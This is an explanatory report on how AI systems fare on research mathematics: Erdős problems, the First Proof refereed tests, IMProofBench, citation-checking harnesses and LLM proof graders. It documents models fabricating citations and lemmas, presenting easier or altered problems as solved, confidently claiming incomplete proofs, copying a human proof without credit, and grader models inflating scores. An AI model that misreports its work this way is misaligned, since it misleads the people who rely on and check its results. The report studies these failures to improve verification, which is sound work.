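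Feng and colleagues found searching the literature the hardest step, harder than checking the proofs. The search should describe the mathematics and leave out Erdős's name, since the paper that settles a problem may not mention him. Sawhney and Sellke found that language models are very good at such searches, but someone has to check the papers the models cite. Aletheia correctly reported that a paper had settled part of problem 1105, but it invented publication details for the paper, which was unpublished. On problem 1040, it relied on a paper that proved the result only under extra assumptions. Finding no earlier solution is weaker evidence than finding one, so Feng and colleagues treat their count of new solutions as an upper limit.

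Tracing the ideas means picking out the few steps a specialist would not call routine and searching for each one separately. A search for only the final theorem would have missed the 2016 paper, because Miller and Cohn supplied a tool for OpenAI's bound but did not prove the bound itself. Referees in a later test of AI proofs also found missing citations, so the problem is not limited to one company's paper.

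### How many Erdős problems has AI solved?

How many Erdős problems AI has solved depends on what counts as solving one. Scientific American reported in February 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October, mostly by finding old papers. In August, according to Quanta Magazine, Bloom's site listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open. The solved total was 483 when Feng and colleagues wrote their paper early in the year, but people working without AI account for some of the increase.

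A stricter count includes only complete solutions that appear to be new. Feng and colleagues, Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, and Adamczewski and Bloom together report 18 by September 2026, excluding one that duplicated a known result. The real number is certainly higher, because hobbyists using public models produced many solutions that those sources do not list individually. The 18 also vary in originality. Barreto and Price solved Problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro in January. Tao considered this a milestone because the solution was more or less autonomous, kept to the spirit of the question and had no known precedent, but Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

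Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to give a cleaner measure. Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Where the wording allowed several readings, Bloom fixed one in advance. Each model gets one attempt per problem, a budget of $300 and no human help, and must prove or disprove the statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but use up its budget before it finishes writing the proof in Lean.

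## The first First Proof test: key claims asserted without proof

The Erdős problems are public, and a model may have been trained on decades of papers about them. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a test that avoided this difficulty by using ten questions from their own current research that they had answered but not yet published. They posted the questions on 5 February, invited anyone to try them, and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February.

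Most of the questions in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) are lemmas from larger works, each with a proof of about five pages or less. The fields range from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. The group first tried about twenty candidate questions on commercial models, and kept a question only if the models found no earlier answer that its author had missed.

### Confident proofs, few of them correct

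Just before the release, the organisers gave the questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and asked for proofs that met the standards of the mathematical literature. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced a confident proof for every question, but only the proofs for questions 9 and 10 were correct. There was at least one exception, question 6, where ChatGPT wrote that it could not answer the question and gave a smaller, correct result instead.

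Both correct proofs were close to published work. Question 9, set by Joe Kileel, was a variant of a theorem Kileel had published with two co-authors in 2024. For question 10, both models used a technique that was not in Tamara Kolda's own solution, and neither cited a source for it. Kolda had to find the source alone, and wrote in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that only the similarity of the two answers suggested the technique was already known.

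The AI companies did better with their own systems. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a newer version of the Google DeepMind agent that had attempted the Erdős problems. Aletheia answered six of the ten questions and returned no solution to the other four. Most of the experts the team consulted judged the six answers correct, though two of the seven who read the answer to question 8 disagreed.

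OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions on 14 February, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five (questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). The company had concluded from the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis that its answer to question 2 was wrong.

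The First Proof rules did not allow human mathematical input. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented. For some questions they also picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI conceded that its process was "not as clean as we would like". Nobody intervened while Aletheia was working, but Feng and colleagues ran two versions of it and used their expertise to choose which answer to put forward.

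Both companies appear to have solved questions 5, 9 and 10. OpenAI alone solved two others and Aletheia alone solved three, which brings the total to eight and leaves questions 1 and 3 unsolved. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* also gives eight as the most that AI had solved "at least partially", compared with three for people using public models. The organisers did not grade the entries, so the total reflects informal agreement among experts. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the magazine that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

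### Citations that do not support the proof

When the organisers released their own solutions, each question's author also commented on the best answers from the internal tests. These comments are a rare record of where AI-written proofs went wrong, written by people who knew the right answers.

Andrew Blumberg, who set question 5, found several *fabricated citations*. Some answers attributed nonexistent lemmas to work by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and one credited the result to an invented paper. Readers can catch these errors by looking up the references.

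A fabrication in an answer to question 2 took more expertise to expose. The question, set by Paul Nelson, comes down to showing that a certain integral is not zero. An integral adds up the values of a function. Here the values are complex numbers, which can be pictured as arrows pointing in various directions, so they could cancel and sum to zero. ChatGPT tried to choose the function so that all the arrows were identical, which would have ruled out cancellation. To justify this, it cited a "standard Howe-vector existence result". Nelson found that the condition this result supposedly guarantees never holds.

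In the simplest case of the question, the integral becomes a Gauss sum. One small example adds four arrows of length 1, pointing at angles of 36°, 72°, 288° and 324°. Placed end to end, they reach a distance of √5, or about 2.24. This sum is nonzero, as the theorem requires, but the arrows partly cancel because they point in different directions. The main difficulty of the question is proving that the arrows never cancel completely in any such sum. ChatGPT relied on a "standard" result instead of proving this.

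Citing a real document can also fail to support a proof. One answer to question 1 quoted a note from the homepage of Martin Hairer, the Fields medallist who set the question, and claimed that it contained a detailed proof, but the note contained only a very short sketch.

### A false premise about random fields

Other answers to question 1 failed because of an *unsupported key claim*, a step that the whole proof depends on but the model asserts without proof or a valid source. The question is about probability measures, which are rules that give every event a probability. Two measures are *equivalent* if they agree on which events have probability zero. A fair die is equivalent to a die weighted towards six if every face of the weighted die can still come up, but it is not equivalent to a die that can never show a six.

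Two measures are *mutually singular* if some event has probability 1 under one of them and probability 0 under the other. With infinitely many random choices, even a small change to a measure can make the new measure and the original mutually singular. For example, if a coin is tossed forever, the share of heads converges to 50% with probability 1 if the coin is fair, but with probability 0 if it lands heads 51% of the time. After any finite number of tosses, however, the two coins give equivalent measures, because every sequence has positive probability with both.

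Hairer's measure, which comes from quantum field theory, describes a random quantity spread through a three-dimensional box. The quantity is a little like the temperature in a room, but so rough that it has no definite value at any single point. Adding the same smooth pattern to every random outcome produces a shifted copy of the measure. Hairer asked whether the original and the shifted copy are equivalent. If they are mutually singular, someone who could examine one outcome in unlimited detail could tell whether it included the extra pattern.

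For a simpler measure, the *free field*, mathematicians already knew that adding a smooth pattern gives an equivalent measure. Let μ be Hairer's measure and ν the free field, and let μ′ and ν′ be their shifted copies. The models' argument then amounts to this:

1. μ is equivalent to ν.
2. ν is equivalent to ν′.
3. ν′ is equivalent to μ′, because adding the same pattern to both measures in step 1 keeps them equivalent.
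4. Therefore μ is equivalent to μ′.

Step 2 is true. Step 4 follows from the first three, because if each measure in a chain has the same probability-zero events as the next, so do the first and last. But step 1 is false, because μ and ν are mutually singular in three dimensions, as 1968 work by the physicist and mathematician James Glimm implies.

Hairer reported that a model took this false equivalence as a premise and reasoned correctly from it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, later gave the question to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of its answers contained the same false claim, described as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory," with no citation or derivation.

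In two dimensions, step 1 is true and the whole argument is a correct proof, which may be why the claim sounds so plausible. A reader who checked only whether each step follows from the earlier ones would find nothing wrong, and AI checkers can make a similar mistake. Sun (2026) found in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* that models asked to judge a whole proof at once accepted about two of ten invalid First Proof answers, ones that presented false specialist facts in a rigorous form.

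Refuting step 1 does not answer Hairer's question, because μ and μ′ could be equivalent to each other without being equivalent to ν. To show that μ and μ′ are not equivalent, Hairer and Jacopo Peroni found an event that separates them. They blur a random outcome, keeping only detail up to some fineness N. They then compute a corrected version of the cube of the blurred field, measure how strongly the result matches the added pattern, and divide that measurement by (log N)^¾. Under μ, the resulting number shrinks to zero as N increases. Under μ′, the pattern contributes an extra term that grows at least as fast as a multiple of log N. After the division, it still grows like (log N)^¼, very slowly but without limit. The event "the number shrinks to zero" therefore has probability 1 under μ and 0 under μ′, just as "the share of heads settles at 50%" separates the two coins.

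Hairer also warns about a tempting shortcut that gives the right answer without proving it. A formal expression for how the two measures compare contains a term that becomes infinite, which correctly suggests that they are mutually singular. But such expressions can fail to converge even when the measures they describe converge to an ordinary limit.

An unsupported claim can also be a real theorem used where it does not apply. The *Euler characteristic* is a number that describes a shape. For a shape made of flat pieces, it is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. If one finite shape covers another twice, its Euler characteristic is twice the other's. For example, a sphere has Euler characteristic 2 and covers a surface with Euler characteristic 1. Some answers to question 7 applied this rule to infinite shapes, where it can fail. Shmuel Weinberger, who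 set the question, described an infinite shape that covers another twice although both have Euler characteristic 1. One of Aletheia's two answers to question 7 made the same mistake.

### Different questions and parts that do not fit

Some models produced a *changed problem*, meaning that they answered an easier or different question and presented it as the one asked. In question 3, Lauren Williams asks for a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states. In the long run, the chain must spend a prescribed share of its time in each state. Certain complicated polynomials determine these shares, but the chain's moves must not depend directly on the polynomials.

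The best answers in the organisers' tests used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which builds such a process from the shares themselves. Suppose a process should spend a third of its time in state A and two-thirds in state B. The algorithm accepts every proposed move from A to B but only half of those from B to A, because A's share is half of B's. In the long run, the process spends twice as much time in B as in A. The method works for any shares, so using it here gives no insight into these polynomials. Other answers replaced the polynomials with a related family, for which Williams and two co-authors had already published a solution.

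An answer can change a question by as little as the order of a few words. Question 2 asked for one function that works for every member of a family, but some answers constructed a different function for each member. Nelson noted that this easier version has a well-known solution, and that the model's output only sometimes included a statement that it had solved a weaker problem. One version of Aletheia also interpreted a technical term in question 5 in an outdated sense, much as the earlier version had misread terms in the Erdős problems.

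In Mohammed Abouzaid's question 8, the models proved several results that were true separately but never showed that these results fit together. A similar difficulty arises with a Möbius strip, made by giving a paper strip a half twist and joining its ends. Each short piece has two sides, which can be painted red and blue, but no choice of colours matches all the way round.

Question 8 concerns a surface in four-dimensional space made of flat faces, four of which meet at every corner. It asks whether one can always smooth the corners and edges while preserving a certain geometric property of the faces. The two best answers correctly smoothed the surface near each corner. One then claimed to choose regions around the edges that did not overlap the regions around the corners, which is impossible because edges end at corners. In the other, smoothing the corners changed the surface's shape near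 the edges, so the method for smoothing the edges no longer applied.

Abouzaid thought both proofs could be repaired, but only with long calculations. Experts disagreed about Aletheia's answer to the same question because of a similar step. None of them found an error in it, but two thought it needed more detail on how to extend the smoothing from the corners along the edges.

### Finding a flaw without reading every line

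Abouzaid knew that the answers to question 8 must have a gap before he found it. The answers put the area around each corner and each edge into a standard position separately, and never discussed whether those choices agreed. Several other organisers also rejected a proof based on its overall strategy and looked for the faulty line only afterwards, if at all.

One way to check an argument is to ask which facts it uses. An argument that never uses the fact that a number is prime cannot prove that all primes greater than 2 are odd, because it would apply equally well to 4. Nikhil Srivastava applied this test to ChatGPT's answer to question 4, which asks about an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real. The inequality is false for polynomials in general, and the answer never used the fact that the roots are real, so it could not have succeeded even if its vague ending had been written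 out in full.

Weinberger did the same for question 7, where the models' proofs relied on only two properties of the shapes involved. A paper by Jim Fowler describes shapes that have both properties and still do what the models had supposedly proved impossible, so no proof that relies on only those two properties can be correct.

Nelson tried the simplest case of question 2 and found that ChatGPT's strategy failed even there. Nelson then searched the text for the first claim that was stronger than the known facts allowed, and found the supposed Howe-vector result. All these tests require knowledge of the subject but take much less time than checking every line.

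### An audit of eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee used the organisers' comments to classify the failures, and called unsupported key claims "premise smuggling". They then tried to detect two of the failures automatically in eight answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three were to question 1, two to question 2 and three to question 5. None of the eight was correct.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's citation detector uses a language model to list every reference in a proof, then searches a preprint archive for each one. A reference passes if an author's surname appears in one of the top three results, or if at least half the words of the title match. Of the 22 references, 16 passed and six were inconclusive. They could not confirm that any of the six was fabricated.

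Some of the citations may still have been unsound. The detector accepted a paper by "J. H. Ravenel", although the mathematician's initials are D. C. It also matched a reference on representation theory to a paper on gravitational waves because the two shared part of an author's name. It never checked whether a paper contained the theorem that the proof attributed to it.

One author also read the proofs and found an unsupported key claim in every one. To catch such claims automatically, the second detector searches for phrases such as "fundamental result", "standard argument", "well-known" and "clearly", and sends each sentence it finds, with some surrounding text, to another language model. That model checks whether the sentence makes a substantial claim that the proof depends on and that has no proof or citation nearby.

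The search found six sentences. The second model crashed on one and confirmed the other five as unsupported claims, which agreed with the human reading. These five came from four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model made its mistake without using any of the listed phrases. One answer to question 2 applied a real theorem about integrals as if an extra factor in the question made no difference, although that factor was the point of the question. Two answers to question 5 applied results from an older setting to a new one without checking that they still held. An answer to question 1 expanded powers of the shifted field as in ordinary algebra, and so left out the growing term that separates the two measures in Hairer's proof.

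Banerjee and Bhattacharjee think that checking whether each named theorem's conditions hold in the proof would have caught three of these four. This check takes mathematical reasoning, not just a keyword search.

Five correct flags out of five is limited evidence that the detector is accurate, because a detector whose flags were right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about once in twenty attempts. All eight proofs in the audit were bad, so it could not measure how often the detector would flag a harmless phrase in a good proof.

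The audit was also limited because only one person read the proofs and it used questions for which the organisers had already reported these kinds of failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker than the models the organisers tested, and far weaker than those available in December 2026. The models the organisers tested had invented lemmas for question 5, but the audit could not confirm any invention by Flash. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest that larger models may try to cite a specific theorem and invent one if none fits, whereas smaller ones rely on vague assurances. They acknowledge that eight proofs cannot settle this.

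Other evidence suggests that unsupported claims are not limited to an old, small model. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert referees still found newer systems attributing the hardest steps to "standard arguments". A common proposal for reducing fabricated citations is to have the model look up sources before it writes. According to the audit, this does not stop a model from asserting a false premise without citing anything, and that point does not depend on the audit's sample size.

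### Checking citations automatically

Stricter citation checks are possible. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a harness, which is code that calls language models repeatedly, in this case to plan, write and check proofs. Before they added a dedicated citation check, they found errors in a "high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5, though they give no figure. The errors included invented theorem statements, wrong attributions and real sources that did not contain the claimed result.

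QED makes five checks on every citation. The table pairs each with an error that it should expose.

| Check | Error it should expose |
|---|---|
| The source exists | The invented paper in an answer to question 5 |
| The title and authors match | "J. H. Ravenel" for D. C. Ravenel |
| The cited statement is at the stated place | Lemmas that are not in the cited work |
| The wording matches the source | A theorem made to sound stronger than it is |
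| The theorem's conditions hold in the proof | The doubling rule applied to infinite shapes |

The first two checks need little mathematics, but the last can be as hard as checking the proof itself. An and colleagues tested these measures by removing them one at a time on two probability problems. Without the citation check, one attempt relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. Without the rule that the writer must state each cited theorem exactly, some attempts misstated a theorem and so misapplied it. Two problems are too few to show how often these failures would happen.

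For claims with no citation, QED requires the model writing the proof to mark each difficult original step and spell it out in full. The marked steps can't use words such as "clearly", and a checking model looks for difficult steps left unmarked. When An and colleagues removed this rule, the writing model worked out the easier half of a proof and only sketched the harder half. QED's rules would have required either a complete proof or an exact source for the equivalence in question 1, and neither can exist because the equivalence is false.

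Even a citation that passes all five checks may lead to a false theorem. Scott Armstrong, Julia Kempe and Remi Munos describe such a risk in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*. They entered First Proof with a team of AI agents, and one agent found a very recent write-up that claimed to prove almost exactly what it needed. They suspected that the write-up came from another entrant. It existed and contained the statement, but nobody had established that its proof was right. After that, they told their agents not to use any reference from 2026. This crude rule also excluded every sound paper published that year, and they would prefer a public register of papers that have passed an audit.

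## The refereed First Proof tests of June and October 2026

Nobody formally graded the First Proof answers in February. The organisers held two more rounds, in June and October 2026, in which specialists refereed every answer without knowing which AI system had written it. They worked much as they would for a mathematics journal, where referees report on whether an argument holds, whether it is new and whether it credits earlier work. Hiding the system's name keeps its reputation from influencing the grades. Referees can judge credit and clarity, which Lean cannot, but they can miss errors that Lean would catch. According to Nature, the June round was the first test to combine research-level problems, questions absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

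### How the June round worked

Each problem came from its contributors' own research and had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Gilbert writes in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the contributors prepared about twenty candidates and tried them on public models. The organisers dropped two because they followed too quickly from known results. In these trials, no model solved any of the final ten problems within the 30 minutes allowed.

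In June the organisers ran all four entrants themselves, whereas in February AI companies had run their own systems. Each entrant had one attempt per problem, a limit of 24 hours and no human help. The entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt, and three harnesses from universities. ProofCouncil came from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that also included Liam Price, one of the hobbyists who had worked on the Erdős problems. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), including Terence Tao, built the Moonshot Harness. Both harnesses relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and technical faults disrupted its run.

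Because of server errors, ProofCouncil had no answer to problem 6, which left 39 solutions. Thirty referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to read the solutions, which were labelled with random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The organisers then settled on one verdict for each.

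The first two grades counted as a pass. An error called for only minor revision if the referee judged that a specialist could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded lower than minor revision, however bad its writing or citations. A pass therefore meant that the mathematics was sound or easily fixed, but a journal might still reject the text.

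| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. Two more problems each had an attempt that referees thought a person could repair with substantial work. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which was in geometry.

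### Careful on the easy steps

The referees' main complaint was that the solutions worked through routine steps in detail but passed over the hardest ones. Two answers to problem 5 show the difference this makes. The problem is to determine whether a quantity that varies along an interval, and is constantly disturbed by random noise, can have more than one long-run statistical pattern. ProofCouncil proved that it can't. Its proof used a new method and established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did, and all three referees called it essentially flawless.

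ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also claimed a complete proof. It correctly showed that one such pattern exists, which is the easy half. To show that there is no other, it cited a theorem as if it applied from every starting state. The theorem applies only from *almost every* state, meaning all except a set with probability zero under the known pattern. A second pattern could involve only those exceptional states, so the proof ruled it out without justification. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating this error.

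Problem 3 shows how a model can overreach. Suppose several coins each land heads with probability p, and each coin has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which, however the weights are chosen, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. This is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 is not one of these values.

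The inequality may hold for every p up to 1/3, but the solution by the problem's contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, proves it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that the full range is about as hard as a conjecture that has been only partly solved in almost 40 years. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both produced purported proofs for the full range, but each proof relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources it cited. Referees found a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas, and a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's would settle a form of another open conjecture. ProofCouncil proved the inequality only when p is 1 divided by a whole number and for one new family of values, and its proof passed.

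When an AI system proves more than the specialists expected, as many have in 2026, the first thing to check is the lemma that supplies the extra strength. The two failed answers came from systems that ran on GPT-5.5 Pro and used much the same pair of lemmas, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

In problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, which made the rest of the proof trivial. It attributed the theorem to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such statement.

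Momus went wrong in problem 10 by inventing a definition for an established term, "proper proximality". The paper it cited was written before anyone had defined the concept for the objects in question. Replacing the term with its definition, as in the test that exposed chronoarithmics, would not reveal this mistake if the reader used Momus's definition, because the result would be a meaningful statement about the wrong property. The reader has to look up the definition in a reliable source.

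### Problem 2: the right words without the source

Richard Schwartz based problem 2 on a theorem he had recently proved, which settled a question that had been open for nearly 50 years. The theorem is that a strip of paper must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius strip without stretching or passing through itself. In problem 2, the strip is made of flat triangles that may change shape in certain ways, and the task is to prove that √3 is still the limit. The original theorem does not cover such strips, so a system would have to find its own proof or recognise that Schwartz's paper was relevant and adapt the argument.

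ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all translated Schwartz's proof. The proof finds two straight segments across the strip that end up perpendicular to each other and in the same plane, an arrangement Schwartz calls a T-pattern. ProofCouncil's solution used the terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and Schwartz's labels B, T, D and H. It followed the paper line by line in places but never cited it. The UCLA solution used the same four labels and cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. One referee, evidently Schwartz, wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. ChatGPT cited the paper only as background for the second half of its proof, although it was the first half that followed the paper closely.

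All three passed with minor revisions because the mathematics was right. Abouzaid and colleagues say that referees would have flagged a human submission like this for plagiarism. The evidence of borrowing is much stronger here than for Erdős problem 935, where two people, or a person and a machine, could plausibly arrive at the same construction independently. The same private terms and the same four letters are unlikely to recur by accident. Unusual vocabulary in an AI-written proof is therefore worth searching for elsewhere, even when every term is clearly defined, because this may lead to the uncredited source.

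### The October results

The October round used ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Testing ran from 2 to 5 October, and thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a plagiarised but valid proof could now score well on correctness and badly on attribution. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems tested, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many problems each solved.

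| System | Main model or models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 left blank |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. Astra solved seven by itself, including the one that ProofCouncil missed. ProofCouncil, which used Astra in a harness, solved two more problems than Astra alone, but its run cost $1,888 compared with Astra's $36, about fifty times as much. MerLean also used Astra in a harness and solved three fewer problems than Astra alone, so a harness doesn't always help.

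Kimi K3 is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Humanize spent about $2,000 on it, and every solution contained major errors. First Proof (2026) says reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

Correct proofs were still often badly written or poorly sourced. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition.

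The June referee reports give several examples of bad exposition. In one correct proof, the UCLA harness used the word "admissible" without defining it, and the referees had to guess that it referred to a condition in the question. In another, it included an unnecessary explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Referees also noted that the solutions to problems 2 and 7 lacked diagrams where a mathematician would expect them. One referee wrote that a flawless solution to problem 6 followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Writing like this makes even a correct proof slower to check and less useful to anyone who wants to know why the theorem is true.

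### When leaving a blank pays

The October test also introduced negative marks, to encourage systems to return nothing rather than a wrong proof. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, then submitting an answer that has probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. A system that aims for the highest expected score should therefore leave a problem blank unless p is more than one half.

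The actual rules differ slightly from this. According to Jiang and colleagues, the correctness score is the referees' average on a scale from −1 to 1, a blank scores 0, and a solution counts as correct if it reaches 0.5. Scores can fall between the extremes, as when Astra scored 0.67 on the problem that ProofCouncil missed. If correct solutions averaged 0.7 and wrong ones −1, submitting would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 1/1.7, or about 59%. If correct solutions scored 1 and wrong ones −0.5, the threshold would drop to a third. The rubric therefore doesn't imply a threshold of exactly one half, but that is a reasonable rule of thumb.

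Negative marks also have no effect on the number of problems solved, the figure in First Proof's headline. Neither a blank nor a wrong proof adds to that number, so a team that cared only about it would always submit an answer. Siege was the only system to gain or lose much from abstaining. It solved three of the five problems it answered, and other systems solved all five that it left blank, so its blanks reflected its own limits rather than unusually hard problems.

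The June rules had given systems no reason to abstain. The prompt OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro said "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". Some systems still admitted that their proofs were incomplete. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 4 made real progress and stated clearly that it did not prove the main result, but it was rejected, just like ChatGPT's answer with the invented theorem. The two are very different for a reader, who does not have to search ProofCouncil's answer for what is missing.

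### Error counts from IMProofBench

Several members of the ProofCouncil team also run *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that records what kind of mistake each proof contains. Mathematicians contribute research-level problems, then grade the answers to their own problems without knowing which model wrote them. In the 2026 revision, which has 77 problems, GPT-5.4 solved 49% completely, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 32%.

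Logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions or false implications, were the most common, appearing in 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. Every other kind of error, including invented results and miscalculations, was well below 20%. Across all models, 10% of the solutions showed a fundamental misunderstanding of a concept. These models date from early 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and the best systems of December have lower error rates.

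The form of the errors may change more slowly than their frequency. Schmitt and colleagues found that a bad proof often contained just one false claim or simplifying assumption that made the problem much easier. The model might introduce it as a "well-known result". Models almost never abstained, even on open problems. Different models sometimes took the same false shortcut, which could look like a consensus to someone comparing their answers.

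IMProofBench also shows that a correct final answer is some evidence of a good proof, but not a substitute for having experts read it. On the 45 questions where both the final answer and the proof were graded, the correlation between the two grades was 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

### Why the two rounds do not add up

Combining the June and October results into a trend, or into one score out of twenty, may be misleading. First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. OpenAI's model rose from five to seven. ProofCouncil rose to nine, which implies seven in June, but it had only six passes then. First Proof is presumably also crediting it with problem 6, which it never answered. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* likewise gave the best June system "six or seven".

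The bigger difficulty is that the rounds measured different things. A pass in June was an editorial verdict that allowed small mathematical errors, while a pass in October was an average score of at least 0.5. October's problems were new and could be longer, most of the models had changed, and only the October scoring rewarded leaving an answer blank. Each round also had only ten problems. Even if the problems were equally hard, a system that solves 60% of them on average would get scores at least two points apart in two rounds about half the time. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) calls First Proof probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but says it has not run long enough for meaningful extrapolation.

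Results from outside the refereed rounds are even harder to compare. Jiang and colleagues ran their own harness, Ansatz, on both sets of problems and report full solutions to nine in each, as graded by a language model. Some searches ran past their original time limit. These results are not comparable with ProofCouncil's nine solutions, which human experts graded.

### Where referees disagreed, and what checking cost

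In June, referees split between pass and fail on only one of the 39 solutions, the UCLA harness's answer to problem 7. Two asked for minor revisions and the third for major ones, and the organisers passed it. Referees disagreed more about the finer grades. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Momus received the same three recommendations for problem 7 ("essentially flawless", minor revisions to citations, and minor revisions to the mathematics), but the final verdict was "essentially flawless" for ChatGPT and "minor revisions" for Momus. The number of passes is therefore more reliable than the number of proofs graded "essentially flawless".

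The referees also debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a claim wrongly attributed to the literature, though the referees thought it was probably true. They spent a lot of time trying to prove it and had some ideas, but decided that filling the gap would take substantial work. Similarly, when different IMProofBench judges graded the same answers, they agreed on the overall score about 90% of the time, but less consistently on matters such as whether an answer was insightful.

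Thirty referees working for two days provide up to 60 days of expert work, or about a day and a half for each of June's 39 solutions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its ten solutions for an average of about $12 each. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct proofs were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Mohammed Abouzaid called "how hard it is to check these solutions" one of the main findings.

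Checking a proof can also turn into rewriting it. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10 took a correct general approach, but one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix it. The organisers published the referees' reports with the solutions, and the June reports have since been used to test whether language models can take over some of the grading.

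## Language models as graders of proofs

Expert referees are slow and expensive, so many people would like a language model to grade proofs written by another model. An early attempt went badly. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, before any solutions could be in their training data. The best models at the time matched top human contestants on the AIME, the olympiad's qualifying exam, but the AIME requires only whole-number answers, while the olympiad requires proofs.

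### The 2025 US olympiad study

Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts with olympiad experience graded the proofs, with two assigned to each problem. They used the usual scale of 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. The six models in the first round of grading, in March 2025, averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points. Petrov and colleagues later added five more models. The best of these, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 12.6, or 30%. Nearly every answer included a claim to have solved the problem.

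Petrov and colleagues then had three models grade the same proofs. Each grader received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded answer. The table compares their marks with the human graders' marks for seven of the eleven models.

| Author of the proofs | Human graders | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
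| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
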